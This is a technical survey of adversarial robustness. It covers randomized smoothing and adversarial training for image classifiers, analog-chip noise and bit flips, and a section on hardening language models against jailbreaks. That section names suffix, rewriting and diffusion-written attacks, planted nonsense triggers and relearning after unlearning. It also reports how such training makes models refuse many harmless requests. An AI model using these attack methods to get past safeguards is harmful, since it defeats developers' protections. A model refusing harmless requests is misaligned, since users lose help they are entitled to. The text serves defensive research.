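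The base network must also classify images correctly under strong noise. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically has a length of about 194, some 300 times the certified radius of 0.64. A network not trained on such noise will often misclassify the noisy copies, so the majority will be small or wrong. Training the base network on noisy images, as described earlier, raises p, and with it the accuracy and the radius.

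Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet, choosing the best σ for each radius:

| Certified Euclidean radius | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Base networks that handle noise better can improve on these 2019 figures, but they cannot raise the limit on the certified radius. An attacker who changes every value of an ImageNet picture by 4/255, the usual ℓ∞ budget, moves it a Euclidean distance of 6.1. With σ = 1.0, the certified radius is only 3.8 even when the network classifies all 100,000 noisy copies the same way. Stronger noise would increase the radius, but clean accuracy has already fallen to 44 percent at σ = 1.0.

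### Noise and adversarial training compared

On 1,000 ImageNet images, Croce and Hein measured 55.3 percent clean accuracy for an adversarially trained network and 28.3 percent robust accuracy against changes with a Euclidean norm of up to 3. The smoothed classifier has 44 percent clean accuracy and 12 percent certified accuracy at the same budget. The true gap in robustness may be smaller, since a stronger attack could lower the 28.3 percent figure and the smoothed classifier may withstand changes that the proof doesn't cover. Adversarial training also gives higher clean accuracy and needs only one run of the network per prediction.

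Noise without a certificate gives much less protection. Averaging the gradients defeats most defences that only add randomness, and for some networks the vote adds no robustness. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a two-class linear classifier leaves all its answers unchanged, so each image is as far from the decision boundary as before. Adversarial training would change that classifier's weights, reducing its reliance on pixels that an attacker can easily overwhelm.

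Training with random noise compares more favorably with adversarial training when no attacker chooses the disturbance. On the CIFAR-10 corruptions, a network trained with Gaussian noise averages 85.0 percent accuracy, compared with 82.8 percent for the large adversarially trained network.

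## Attacks on language models

Attackers often try to jailbreak a language model, which means getting it to answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. Adversarial training can cut the success rate of a familiar attack from most requests to a few percent. But it fails against some attacks not used in training, and it makes models refuse many harmless requests. The usual method disturbs numbers inside the model instead of the text of the prompt. This lowers the loss around each training prompt, but a flatter loss surface there can't explain all of the gain in robustness.

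### Why text is harder

An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, but tokens are discrete, so attacks on text have to search through combinations of them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a request. GCG, a well-known suffix attack, uses gradients to narrow this search but still tests hundreds of candidates at every step. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2, an earlier method that trains on such suffixes, needs 2,570 passes through the model for each attack, even with a shortened search.

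It is also unclear what counts as a small change to a text. Adding the word "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewording can preserve it. Safety training therefore usually aims instead to make the model avoid harmful output whatever the prompt, as Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. An attack on an image classifier usually raises the loss on the correct answer, but an attack on a language model usually raises the probability of one particular harmful answer.

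### Perturbing the embeddings

A language model's first layer turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can change gradually. Xhonneux and colleagues attack these numbers with a method much like PGD. Each training example has a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal ("Sorry, I can't do that"). The training program

1. converts the request into embeddings;
2. changes them in ten small steps that raise the probability of the harmful answer, keeping the change to each token within a budget;
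3. updates the weights so that the refusal becomes more likely, and the harmful answer less likely, when the embeddings are disturbed in this way.

For the 7-billion-parameter models, the budget was 5 to 7.5 percent of the average length of an embedding. Each attack takes 20 passes through the model instead of 2,570.

If x is the harmful request and δ the change to its embeddings, the program minimizes, apart from constant weights,

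−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary request).

The last term comes from ordinary conversations. Without it, a model can lower the loss by refusing everything. A variant called CAPO does not use these conversations. It trains the model toward a fixed increase in its preference for refusing, relative to the original model, instead of increasing that preference without limit.

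Xhonneux and colleagues tested 40 harmful requests, so one successful attack counts for 2.5 percent. In the rewriting attack, another language model rewords the request. The conversation score is out of 10, and the other figures are percentages:

| Model and training | Suffix attack succeeds | Rewriting attack succeeds | Conversation score | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25 | 40 | 8.14 | 97.5 |
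| Phi-3-mini, with conversations | 5 | 40 | 7.39 | 65 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0 | 0 | 7.53 | 90 |
| Gemma-2B, original | 70 | 27.5 | 5.76 | 100 |
| Gemma-2B, with conversations | 5 | 15 | 4.64 | 100 |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 17.5 | 12.5 | 4.58 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5 | 90 | 6.74 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B, with conversations | 17.5 | 77.5 | 5.81 | 100 |

Training on embeddings protected all three models against suffixes made of real tokens, but its protection against rewriting was uneven. MMLU scores fell by less than 4 points. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO without perturbations, the success of the suffix attack hardly changed, so the perturbations are essential to this method.

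### Perturbing the activations

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) perturbs the activations of a hidden layer instead. Deeper layers represent the input more abstractly, so a failure that few prompts trigger may be easier to produce there. The attack raises the loss on the correct output, so the training needs no examples of the failure.

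They compared latent training with embedding attacks and with random noise of the same size in the hidden layer. One test ran a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries on deceptive examples written by people. Latent training gave the best results when ordinary accuracy and robustness mattered about equally, but by their overall measure it improved on embedding attacks by only about 1 percent. They also planted hidden triggers in Llama-2-7B-chat that made it produce nonsense. Latent training removed the triggers better than embedding attacks did with one data set and worse with another. In some runs, all three methods strengthened the triggers.

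Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) did so in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, using perturbations that push the model towards a specific harmful answer. They disturbed the embeddings and four layers spread through the network, each with its own budget. These are their results for Llama-3-8B, in percent:

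| | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix attack succeeds | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Rewriting attack succeeds | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Attack that starts the model's answer succeeds | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| MMLU score | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |

Here refusal training without perturbations accounts for most of the gain against two of the attacks, unlike in Xhonneux and colleagues' control experiment. Only the version with perturbations helped against rewriting. That version perturbed embeddings and activations together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the hidden layers contributed.

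Robustness also depends on where the defence is applied. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, freeze a language model used as a classifier and train a small correction to its activations. Correcting only the last token left the model vulnerable, because attention carries the perturbation from earlier tokens. Correcting the last several tokens of the prompt, in an early or middle layer, worked much better. To save computation, they also design the perturbations on a copy of the model with some neurons removed. Together, these changes cut the computation per training step by 29.6 percent, with a moderate loss of robustness.

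### Combining rewordings with perturbations

Rewriting attacks can move a prompt far from anything in the training data. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, therefore start about half of their training attacks from a reworded request and perturb the embeddings of that. They count a request as broken if asking directly, or any of six attacks, produces a harmful answer. The harmless requests come from XSTest and only sound harmful. All figures are percentages:

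| Training | Llama-3-8B, requests broken | Llama-3-8B, harmless answered | Qwen2.5-32B, requests broken | Qwen2.5-32B, harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 98.0 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 82.5 | 48.4 | 82.5 | 42.0 |
| Rewordings | 70 | 84.4 | 100 | 92.0 |
| Both combined | 25 | 40.0 | 7.5 | 47.2 |

The first three rows look much worse than the earlier results because a defence that stops five attacks but fails against the sixth still counts as broken. Combining the two methods on the same prompt also worked better than switching between them. For Llama-3-8B, switching left 37.5 percent of requests broken. The attacks have to be updated as the model changes. When Dékány and colleagues prepared them all in advance on the original model, the share of broken requests rose from 25 to 52.5 percent.

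### Refusing harmless requests

The combined method makes both models refuse more than half of the harmless XSTest requests. This problem hardly shows up in knowledge tests, as MMLU scores fell by less than 2 points.

Researchers usually run MMLU without the formatting that marks a conversation, and models may refuse far less in that mode. Xhonneux and colleagues restored the formatting and found that a model trained with R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions. It also refused "Tell me a story" but answered when they put the same request as a polite question. The model had partly learned to refuse requests because of their phrasing, and it answered only 42.5 percent of 40 harmless requests phrased like "Tell me a story".

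The measured drop in helpfulness also depends on how difficult the harmless requests are. Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama-3-8B models answered 99.8 percent of the harmless requests in their own test. When Dékány and colleagues tested the released version on XSTest, it answered 63.6 percent.

Adversarial training can also make answers worse without turning them into refusals. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, used a language model to compare the trained models' answers with those of an older model. Training on perturbed embeddings lowered the share of comparisons won from 91.1 to 77.1 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 91.0 to 15.8 percent for Mistral-7B.

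Stronger training can increase the number of refusals. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give more weight to the examples on which the model does worst. In place of the average loss, they minimize an expression based on

λ log(average of exp(loss/λ)).

If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, setting λ = 1 gives the hardest one 95 percent of the weight instead of 25 percent. Adding this weighting to CAPO cut the average attack success rate on Mistral-7B from 44.1 to 20.6 percent. On Llama-3-8B, one version stopped every attack in the test, but the model answered only 65 percent of simple harmless requests. Another version, which recalculates λ at every step, kept the model about as useful as before but lowered attack success only from 6.3 to 4.5 percent.

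### Attacks unseen in training

Hu and colleagues tested several defences against an attack that none of the earlier methods had trained on. A diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, writes a prompt to fit a given harmful answer. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests, in percent:

| Training | Suffix | Rewriting | Random variations | Diffusion model | Any attack | Harmless answered |
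|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Perturbed activations | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Rewordings, suffixes and embeddings | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Diffusion prompts and embeddings | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

The harmless requests again come from XSTest, but the original model scores 66 percent here and 98 percent in Dékány and colleagues' test, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

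Robustness carries over to some attacks not used in training. The model trained only on perturbed embeddings resisted suffixes, rewritings and random variations, but it had almost no protection against the diffusion model's prompts. Hu and colleagues explain this by two separate gaps in the training. Embedding attacks find the worst point near a known prompt, but they don't reach natural prompts far from all the known ones.

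Their own method, in the last row, perturbs the embeddings of prompts written by the diffusion model. The 32 percent shows that the defence works for new requests, but not that it transfers to a new kind of attack, because the diffusion model wrote both the training prompts and the attack prompts. In a separate experiment, using 16 prompts instead of one for each harmful behaviour lowered the diffusion attack's success from 54 to 22 percent.

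### Does a flatter surface explain the gain?

Adversarial training lowers the loss within the perturbation budget. Xhonneux and colleagues found that their trained models resisted embedding attacks of the size used in training better than the original models did. Attacks of unlimited size broke every model, which suggests that gradient masking does not explain the improvement. The loss under embedding attacks also correlated at 0.99 with the loss under the suffix attack, but the reported significance level implies that this correlation was computed from only four models.

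But real attacks lie far outside the region that the training covers. If the embeddings of two tokens have the same length and are at right angles, replacing one token with the other moves the embedding by 1.4 times its length, which is 28 times a budget of 5 percent of that length. Hu and colleagues set no budget, limiting only the number of attack steps, and their training still works. The models have apparently learned something more general than ignoring small disturbances, perhaps recognizing harmful requests more reliably.

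Smoothness penalties discourage changes in a model's output when the input changes slightly, either at random or in the worst direction. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), they usually require fewer resources than adversarial training but can be less effective against targeted attacks.

Fu and Wang offer a theory of why embedding perturbations help against changes to the input. They study a simplified transformer that learns linear relationships from examples in its prompt, and prove an upper limit on its error under attack. The limit falls as training allows larger perturbations in embedding space. It also depends on how unevenly the embedding matrix stretches changes in different directions, but it contains no measure of curvature.

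They therefore added a penalty on uneven stretching and tested it on six language models. Vicuna-7B won 65.1 percent of comparisons with the penalty and 36.7 percent without it, but the suffix attack succeeded somewhat more often (16.4 instead of 12.6 percent). However, they also reduced the weight of the adversarial term from 0.5 to 0.1, which could by itself explain the better answers. Changing the penalty's strength made little consistent difference, so the experiment only weakly supports the theory.

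### Larger models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compared models of different sizes on several classification tasks and found that, without safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to benefit from adversarial training. At every size, attackers gained more from additional computation than defenders did, although the trend suggests that defenders could gain the advantage with much larger models.

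Dékány and colleagues tested attacks on the chat models Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Without adversarial training, the attacks succeeded on every request for both models. After the combined training, they succeeded on six of 40 requests (15 percent) for the smaller model and three of 40 (7.5 percent) for the larger one. These counts are too small to establish a trend with model size.

### Hostile fine-tuning

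Anyone who has a model's weights can also attack it by training it further. Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model (unlearning), but a little fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back. As with chip errors, the same change to the weights applies to every input, so flatness over the weights is directly relevant.

*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia et al., 2025) applies SAM to unlearning. Ordinary unlearning looks for weights at which the model no longer shows the unwanted knowledge. If those weights lie in a sharp valley of the loss surface, a small change to them is enough to restore the knowledge. SAM looks for weights at which the knowledge stays suppressed even after the most damaging small change. Fan and colleagues found that smoothing the loss significantly improved resistance to relearning, and that SAM was particularly effective.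 SAM also helped against jailbreak prompts.

*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) uses SAM to remove hallucinations more durably from models that process both images and text. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb the activations during unlearning, rather than the weights, and report that an attacker then needs more examples to restore the knowledge.

SAM protects only a limited region around the weights, but someone who fine-tunes a model has no fixed limit on how far they can move them. Suppose the knowledge stays suppressed within a distance of 0.1, and each step of fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.01 in the most damaging direction. The first ten steps then achieve little, but the eleventh may start to restore the knowledge. A flat surface can make the knowledge harder to restore, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

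## Whether protection against chip errors and against attacks carries over

Training for chip noise makes image classifiers somewhat harder to attack, and running them on a noisy chip makes them harder still. But an attacker who takes the hardware into account can remove much of the chip's protection. Adversarial training, which trains networks on attacked images, makes them lose more accuracy to hardware errors than ordinary networks do.

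### Attacks on a real analog chip

Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, tested this on a real 64-core phase-change chip. They trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, retrained it with 8 percent random noise on the weights, and compared five versions:

| Version | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network, exact arithmetic | 88.42% |
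| Retrained network, exact arithmetic | 87.80% |
| Retrained network, simulated digital chip with 4-bit weights | 86.56% |
| Retrained network, simulated analog chip | 84.85% |
| Retrained network, real analog chip | 84.31% |

They attacked each version with PGD, Square Attack and OnePixel, which changes only a few pixels. The last two don't use gradients. They measured each attack's success rate, the share of correctly classified images that it makes the network misclassify. Even a two-step PGD attack had a success rate of 85 percent on the original network.

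All three attacks succeeded most often on the original network, followed by the retrained network, the digital chip, and the real analog chip. The analog chip was more robust than the original network, but its clean accuracy was 4.11 points lower.

The gain from retraining alone is the easiest to interpret. The retrained network ran with exact arithmetic, so no chip noise could mislead the attacker.

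The gain on the real chip is harder to judge because Lammie and colleagues designed the attacks against it on the simulated chip, whereas they attacked every other version directly. But even under direct attack, the simulated chip was about as robust as the real one.

The success rate also makes a noisy chip look more robust than it is, because it leaves out images that the chip misclassifies because of noise alone, and these are probably easy to attack. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20 percent of the images that the original network gets right. If all of the 4.11 points of accuracy lost to noise came from the images on which the attack succeeds, the success rate would fall to 16 percent without any gain in robustness.

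Simulations of two larger networks gave the same ranking. On the simulated chip, the accuracy of a network that identified 10,000 species of plants and animals fell from 60.09 to 57.66 percent. The accuracy of the language model RoBERTa, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 86.20 to 81.96 percent.

### Which noise protects

To find the source of the protection, Lammie and colleagues simulated one kind of noise at a time and adjusted its strength until it lowered accuracy by 5 points. Noise in each layer's output protected the network better than noise in its weights. They suggest this is because the effect of weight noise depends on the input, while the size of output noise does not. Rounding contributed very little.

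The protection was the same whether the noise changed with every multiplication or stayed fixed after programming. This would make sense if much of the protection came from differences between the network that the attacker studied and the one that ran. It would be surprising if the protection came from randomness, because fixed errors only produce a slightly different network, which an attacker who knows those errors can attack in the usual way.

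More noise gave more protection and lower accuracy. Weight noise that lowered accuracy by only 1 or 2.5 points gave some protection, but much less than the chip did. Lammie and colleagues therefore expect the protection to shrink as engineers make analog chips more precise, though designers could add noise on purpose.

Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2025) studied neural networks that run on memristors, which are fault-prone memory cells that store a weight as an adjustable resistance. In *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, they found that accounting for the devices' imperfections during training made the networks significantly more robust to attacks, even with limited knowledge of which imperfections would occur in use. They add that researchers have not yet studied extensively how vulnerable these systems are to attacks.

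### When the attacker knows about the hardware

An attack designed on exact hardware may fail on an analog chip simply because the chip computes something slightly different. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, separated this effect from real robustness. They simulated crossbars with errors caused by wire resistance and other circuit effects, then ran PGD with and without knowledge of the hardware. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, using the crossbar with the largest errors:

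| | Budget 1/255 | Budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hardware | 19.64% | 0.51% |
| Crossbar, attacker unaware of it | 54.98% | 17.22% |
| Crossbar, attacker uses it | 28.84% | 1.87% |

At a budget of 1/255, the crossbar adds 35 points against an unaware attacker but only 9 against an informed one. At 2/255, only a quarter of the usual budget for CIFAR-10, it adds 17 points against an unaware attacker and little more than 1 against an informed one.

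The crossbar can even make a network more vulnerable to attack. In another test, the attacker trained substitute networks to imitate the target and designed attacks on the substitutes, with a budget of 4/255. When the substitutes imitated the exact network, accuracy was 18.91 percent on exact hardware and 30.35 percent on the crossbar. When they imitated the crossbar's outputs, accuracy on the crossbar fell to 1.27 percent.

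The strongest apparent evidence that the crossbar protects against attacks comes from Square Attack. With the same budget and an unaware attacker, accuracy was 9.29 percent on exact hardware and 71.18 percent on the crossbar. Because this attack uses no gradients, Roy and colleagues conclude that analog hardware gives robustness by changing the classification itself. But the attack stops as soon as the exact network misclassifies the image, so many attacked images probably lie just beyond the decision boundary, where almost any small change to the computation could restore the right answer. Rounding the input to 4 bits gave 75.85 percent, slightly better than the crossbar. When the attacker searched on a crossbar like the target's, with a larger budget but only 30 queries, accuracy was 66.60 percent, compared with 67.50 percent on exact hardware.

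Roy and colleagues also compared the crossbar with a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. Against an unaware attacker with a budget of 1/255, that defence kept 64.26 percent accuracy, more than the crossbar did. Athalye and colleagues had reduced the same defence's accuracy to zero by averaging gradients over ten random draws. High accuracy against an unaware attacker is therefore weak evidence of robustness against an informed one.

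An attacker needs accurate information about the target's hardware, because an attack designed on the wrong crossbar can be weaker than one that ignores the hardware. At a perturbation size of 1/255, accuracy was 43.45 percent under an attack designed on a crossbar with much larger errors than the target's, compared with 17.56 percent under an attack that ignored the hardware.

### Attacks with the chip in the loop

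Lammie and colleagues also gave the attacker full access to the real chip. For PGD, the attacker

1. sends 2,000 random inputs through each array and finds the weights that best explain the outputs;
2. runs an image through the chip and records the inputs to every layer and the final output;
3. uses the estimated weights to compute the slopes digitally, as if the arithmetic were exact;
4. changes the image and repeats steps 2 and 3.

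They tested this on 1,000 images. The attacks did more damage than those designed on the simulated chip, but they still succeeded less often than attacks on the digital chip did. This looks more favourable to analog hardware than Roy and colleagues' results, but the two tests differ in several ways:

| | Roy and colleagues | Lammie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Simulated resistive crossbar | Real phase-change chip |
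| Errors | Same for the same weights and inputs | Partly fixed, partly new at every multiplication |
| Training for chip errors | No | Yes |
| Forward pass in the attack | On the crossbar | On the chip |
| Slopes | Digital, known weights | Digital, estimated weights |
| Averaging over noise | Unnecessary | For the weights only |

Averaging is probably the most important difference. In Roy and colleagues' simulation, running an image twice gives the same result, so an attacker learns nothing new from a second pass. On the real chip, the weight estimate averages over many multiplications, but each attack step uses the activations and output of a single noisy pass. Attacks on other randomized defences became much stronger when researchers averaged over about 10 to 20 passes per step.

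Noise can also mislead an attacker who doesn't use gradients. Suppose a change to the image raises the loss by 0.05 and each measurement of the loss has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the attacker measures the loss once before and once after the change, the loss appears to rise only 64 percent of the time. Averaging 20 measurements before and 20 after increases this to 94 percent. The chip's success against OnePixel therefore doesn't show that its protection would hold against an attacker who takes more measurements.

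Averaging would make an attack slower. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so the attacker can't run steps in parallel, and the weights drift in the meantime. An attack designed on one chip also fits that chip's particular errors, so it is less useful against many devices. These obstacles make the chip harder for an attacker to study, but they don't necessarily make its answers more stable.

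### Adversarially trained networks on analog hardware

Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, tested whether adversarial training protects against chip errors. They trained four ResNets both ordinarily and on attacked images with budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8 levels, then ran them on two simulated crossbars without any hardware-aware training. On the more accurate crossbar, ordinary networks lost an average of 3.4 points of clean accuracy and adversarially trained ones lost 6.2. On the less accurate crossbar, they lost 6.4 and 10.3 points respectively. The largest loss was 20.12 points.

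These are the results for a ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10, with the less accurate crossbar. The attacker used PGD and didn't know about the crossbar:

| Training | Hardware | No attack | Attack, 2 levels | Attack, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Exact | 89.85% | 1.02% | about 0% |
| | Crossbar | 86.51% | 6.53% | about 0% |
| Adversarial, 2 levels | Exact | 84.55% | 69.42% | 16.20% |
| | Crossbar | 75.98% | 66.26% | 27.79% |
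| Adversarial, 6 levels | Exact | 75.22% | 67.25% | 37.69% |
| | Crossbar | 69.27% | 62.88% | 42.20% |

For adversarially trained networks, the crossbar helped against PGD only when the attack budget was larger than the training budget. Within the training budget, the network already resisted most attacks, so the crossbar's errors mainly lowered its accuracy. Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread as those errors gave less than half the largest gain. Tao and colleagues did not test an attacker who used the crossbar, so the gain of up to 11.6 points might shrink, as a gain did in Roy and colleagues' earlier study.

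Tao and colleagues give two explanations for the extra sensitivity. The first is that later layers of adversarially trained networks suppress noise less well. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, each with random noise of 0.1, so the noise in the sum is about 0.14. If the inputs are 1 and 1, the sum is 2 and the noise is 7 percent of it. If they are 1 and −0.5, the sum is 0.5 and the noise is 28 percent of it. A layer therefore suppresses noise best when its weights match the signals it normally receives. Tao and colleagues found a weaker match in later layers after adversarial training, though some differences were tiny. For example, one measure of this match for the last two convolutional layers of a ResNet-20 averaged 0.1325 with ordinary training and 0.1304 with adversarial training.

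Tao and colleagues' other explanation is that adversarial training ends in sharp minima, where small weight errors raise the loss more. They cite Liu and colleagues' finding of greater curvature, but that finding concerns the loss on attacked images. Clean accuracy on a chip depends on the loss on ordinary images, and Tao and colleagues did not measure the curvature of that loss over the weights.

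Adversarial training is also unlikely to protect much against chip errors, because it disturbs only the input. Chip errors arise in every layer, and some small weight errors have effects that no small change to the input could reproduce. Suppose a layer passes on its first input unchanged and multiplies its second by 0.01. With inputs of 1 and 1, the outputs are 1 and 0.01. If an error adds 0.05 to the weight from the first input to the second output, that output becomes 0.06. An attacker changing only the input would have to raise the second input from 1 to 6 to get the same result. A network could therefore tolerate every small change to its input and still fail because of a small weight error.

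### Bit flips and scaling factors

The same weakness appears on digital hardware. Fasfous, Frickenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Scaling Factors*, flipped bits in the weights and activations of CIFAR-10 networks while they ran on an 8-bit accelerator. They tested 90 error patterns on 10,000 images and counted a failure whenever the network's answer changed. Adversarial training raised the average failure rate from 29 to 47 percent for a ResNet-20 and from 22 to 43 percent for a ResNet-56.

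They traced this to the scaling factors that convert stored integers into real values. Flipping the second-highest bit of an 8-bit number changes the integer by 64. With a scaling factor of 0.02, the real value changes by 1.28, but with a factor of 0.14 it changes by 8.96. Adversarial training made some layers' scaling factors up to about seven times as large, because the network had to handle a wider range of values.

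To shrink the scaling factors, Fasfous and colleagues increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The factors in the convolutional layers returned to ordinary levels, but the ResNet-56's failure rate fell only from 43 to 36 percent, compared with 22 percent for the ordinary network. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the batch normalization layers, whose parameters the penalty does not shrink directly. The penalty reduced only the failures caused by errors in the activations, while failures from flipped weight bits became slightly more common.

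Large values cause similar problems with bit flips and with analog noise. On analog chips, the largest weight in a column determines the size of the errors. If adversarial training widens the range of the weights, it could both increase the chip's errors and make the network more sensitive to them.

Training against attacks and rounding error at once may help. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) also found that rounding the weights harms adversarially trained networks, and proposed a method that minimizes the losses from both together. On CIFAR-10, the method's accuracy under attack was on average 27.84 percent better than that of the next best method compared.

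### Images that fail on analog hardware

A result from 2026 seems at first to favour a closer link between the two kinds of robustness. Sharma, Ravikumar and colleagues (2026), in *Input Loss Curvature as a Predictor of Sample Vulnerability to Hardware-Noise*, measured the curvature of the loss around each image by moving the image slightly in ten random directions and recording how much the gradient changed. They then simulated analog chips with rounding, weight noise and drift, without any retraining, and counted the images that the network classified correctly only on exact hardware. The table compares the tenth of images with the lowest curvature with the tenth with the highest:

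| Network and data | Failures, lowest curvature | Failures, highest curvature |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.14% | 3.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.34% | 13.75% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 8.54% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 73.69% | 94.93% |

Images on sharper parts of the input surface failed more often in every case. The ImageNet figures are little guide to how a usable chip would behave, because the network failed on most images regardless of curvature.

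This comparison covers different images in one network, so it does not show that flattening the input surface would protect the network from chip errors. Adversarial training flattens that surface, yet Tao and colleagues found that it increases the damage from those errors. Images with high curvature tended to be blurred, partly hidden or seen from unusual angles. They may simply be hard to classify, so that any disturbance can change the answer.

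Sharma and colleagues suggest sending high-curvature images to digital hardware and processing the rest on the analog chip. Their curvature measure would not work for this as it stands, because it requires the correct label and several gradient calculations on digital hardware, which take more compute than classifying the image there. A practical system would need an estimate that takes less compute.

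### SAM and attacks on inputs

SAM perturbs the weights during training, yet it gives some protection against attacks on inputs. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) reported this gain, with no loss of clean accuracy, in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*. Zhang and colleagues used AutoAttack to measure the gain described earlier. AutoAttack includes a search that doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation.

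Their theory uses a simple classification task with one strong feature, which small changes can't reverse, and many weak features, which they can. Each weak feature has an average value of η in the direction of the correct class. The theory measures robustness by the weight on the strong feature relative to the total weight on the weak ones. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training with budget ε multiplies this ratio by

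η/(η − ε),

while SAM with a small weight shift ρ multiplies it by about

1 + (2/3)ρ².

With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, adversarial training raises the ratio by 11 percent. SAM needs a shift of about 0.41 to do the same, and with a shift of 0.01 it raises the ratio by less than 0.01 percent. The 0.01 for adversarial training and the 0.41 for SAM measure changes to different things, so the factor of 41 between them has no general meaning. But in both the formulas and the experiments, the two methods favour robust features, and SAM does so less strongly.

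The linear-layer identity is another reason to expect some of the robustness to weight changes to carry over to input changes. It is only a partial reason, because SAM and hardware-aware training usually apply the same weight change to a whole batch of images.

| Training | Protection against chip errors | Protection against attacks on inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated chip errors | Strong, especially for image and speech networks | Some; untested against attacks that average over the chip's noise |
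| SAM | Moderate for weight errors, weak for activation noise | Some, at small budgets |
| Attacks on the weights | Strong for random weight errors | Unknown |
| Attacks on the inputs | None; greater loss of accuracy | Strong within the training budget |

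## The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training makes image classifiers less accurate on unattacked images. On CIFAR-10, a standard network's accuracy drops by about 8 percentage points. For language models, the main drawback is that they refuse more harmless requests. Training with random noise usually lowers accuracy much less, and mild noise sometimes raises it. Researchers disagree about whether the drop from adversarial training is unavoidable. A simple example proves that it can be unavoidable, but much of the drop on photographs seems to come from having too little training data.

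### An example where robustness must cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task with two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95 percent of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature is the label times 3/√d, plus normal noise with standard deviation 1.

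With d = 10,000, a weak feature averages only 0.03 in the direction of the label, so its sign matches the label 51.2 percent of the time. Together, the weak features predict the label better than the strong one does. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to 0.01, a third of the signal, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.87 percent of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 6/√d, or 0.06. This is far too small to reverse the strong feature, but it moves the average of the weak ones from 0.03 to −0.03. The accuracy of a classifier that relies on the weak features drops from 99.87 to 0.13 percent. A classifier that relies only on the strong feature scores 95 percent with or without the attack, so it is robust but almost 5 points less accurate on clean data.

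Even a classifier built with exact knowledge of the data distribution can't avoid this tradeoff. In 5 percent of unattacked inputs, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are right, so a very accurate classifier has to follow the weak ones when the two disagree. An attack makes them disagree in the other 95 percent of inputs too, but there the strong feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases, and the second is 19 times as common. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean error δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. Clean accuracy of 99 percent therefore allows at most 19 percent robust accuracy, and 96 percent allows at most 76 percent.

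Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in handwritten digits. They trained ordinary linear classifiers only on pixels that correlated well with the label, and these classifiers were fairly robust. Adding pixels with weaker correlations raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

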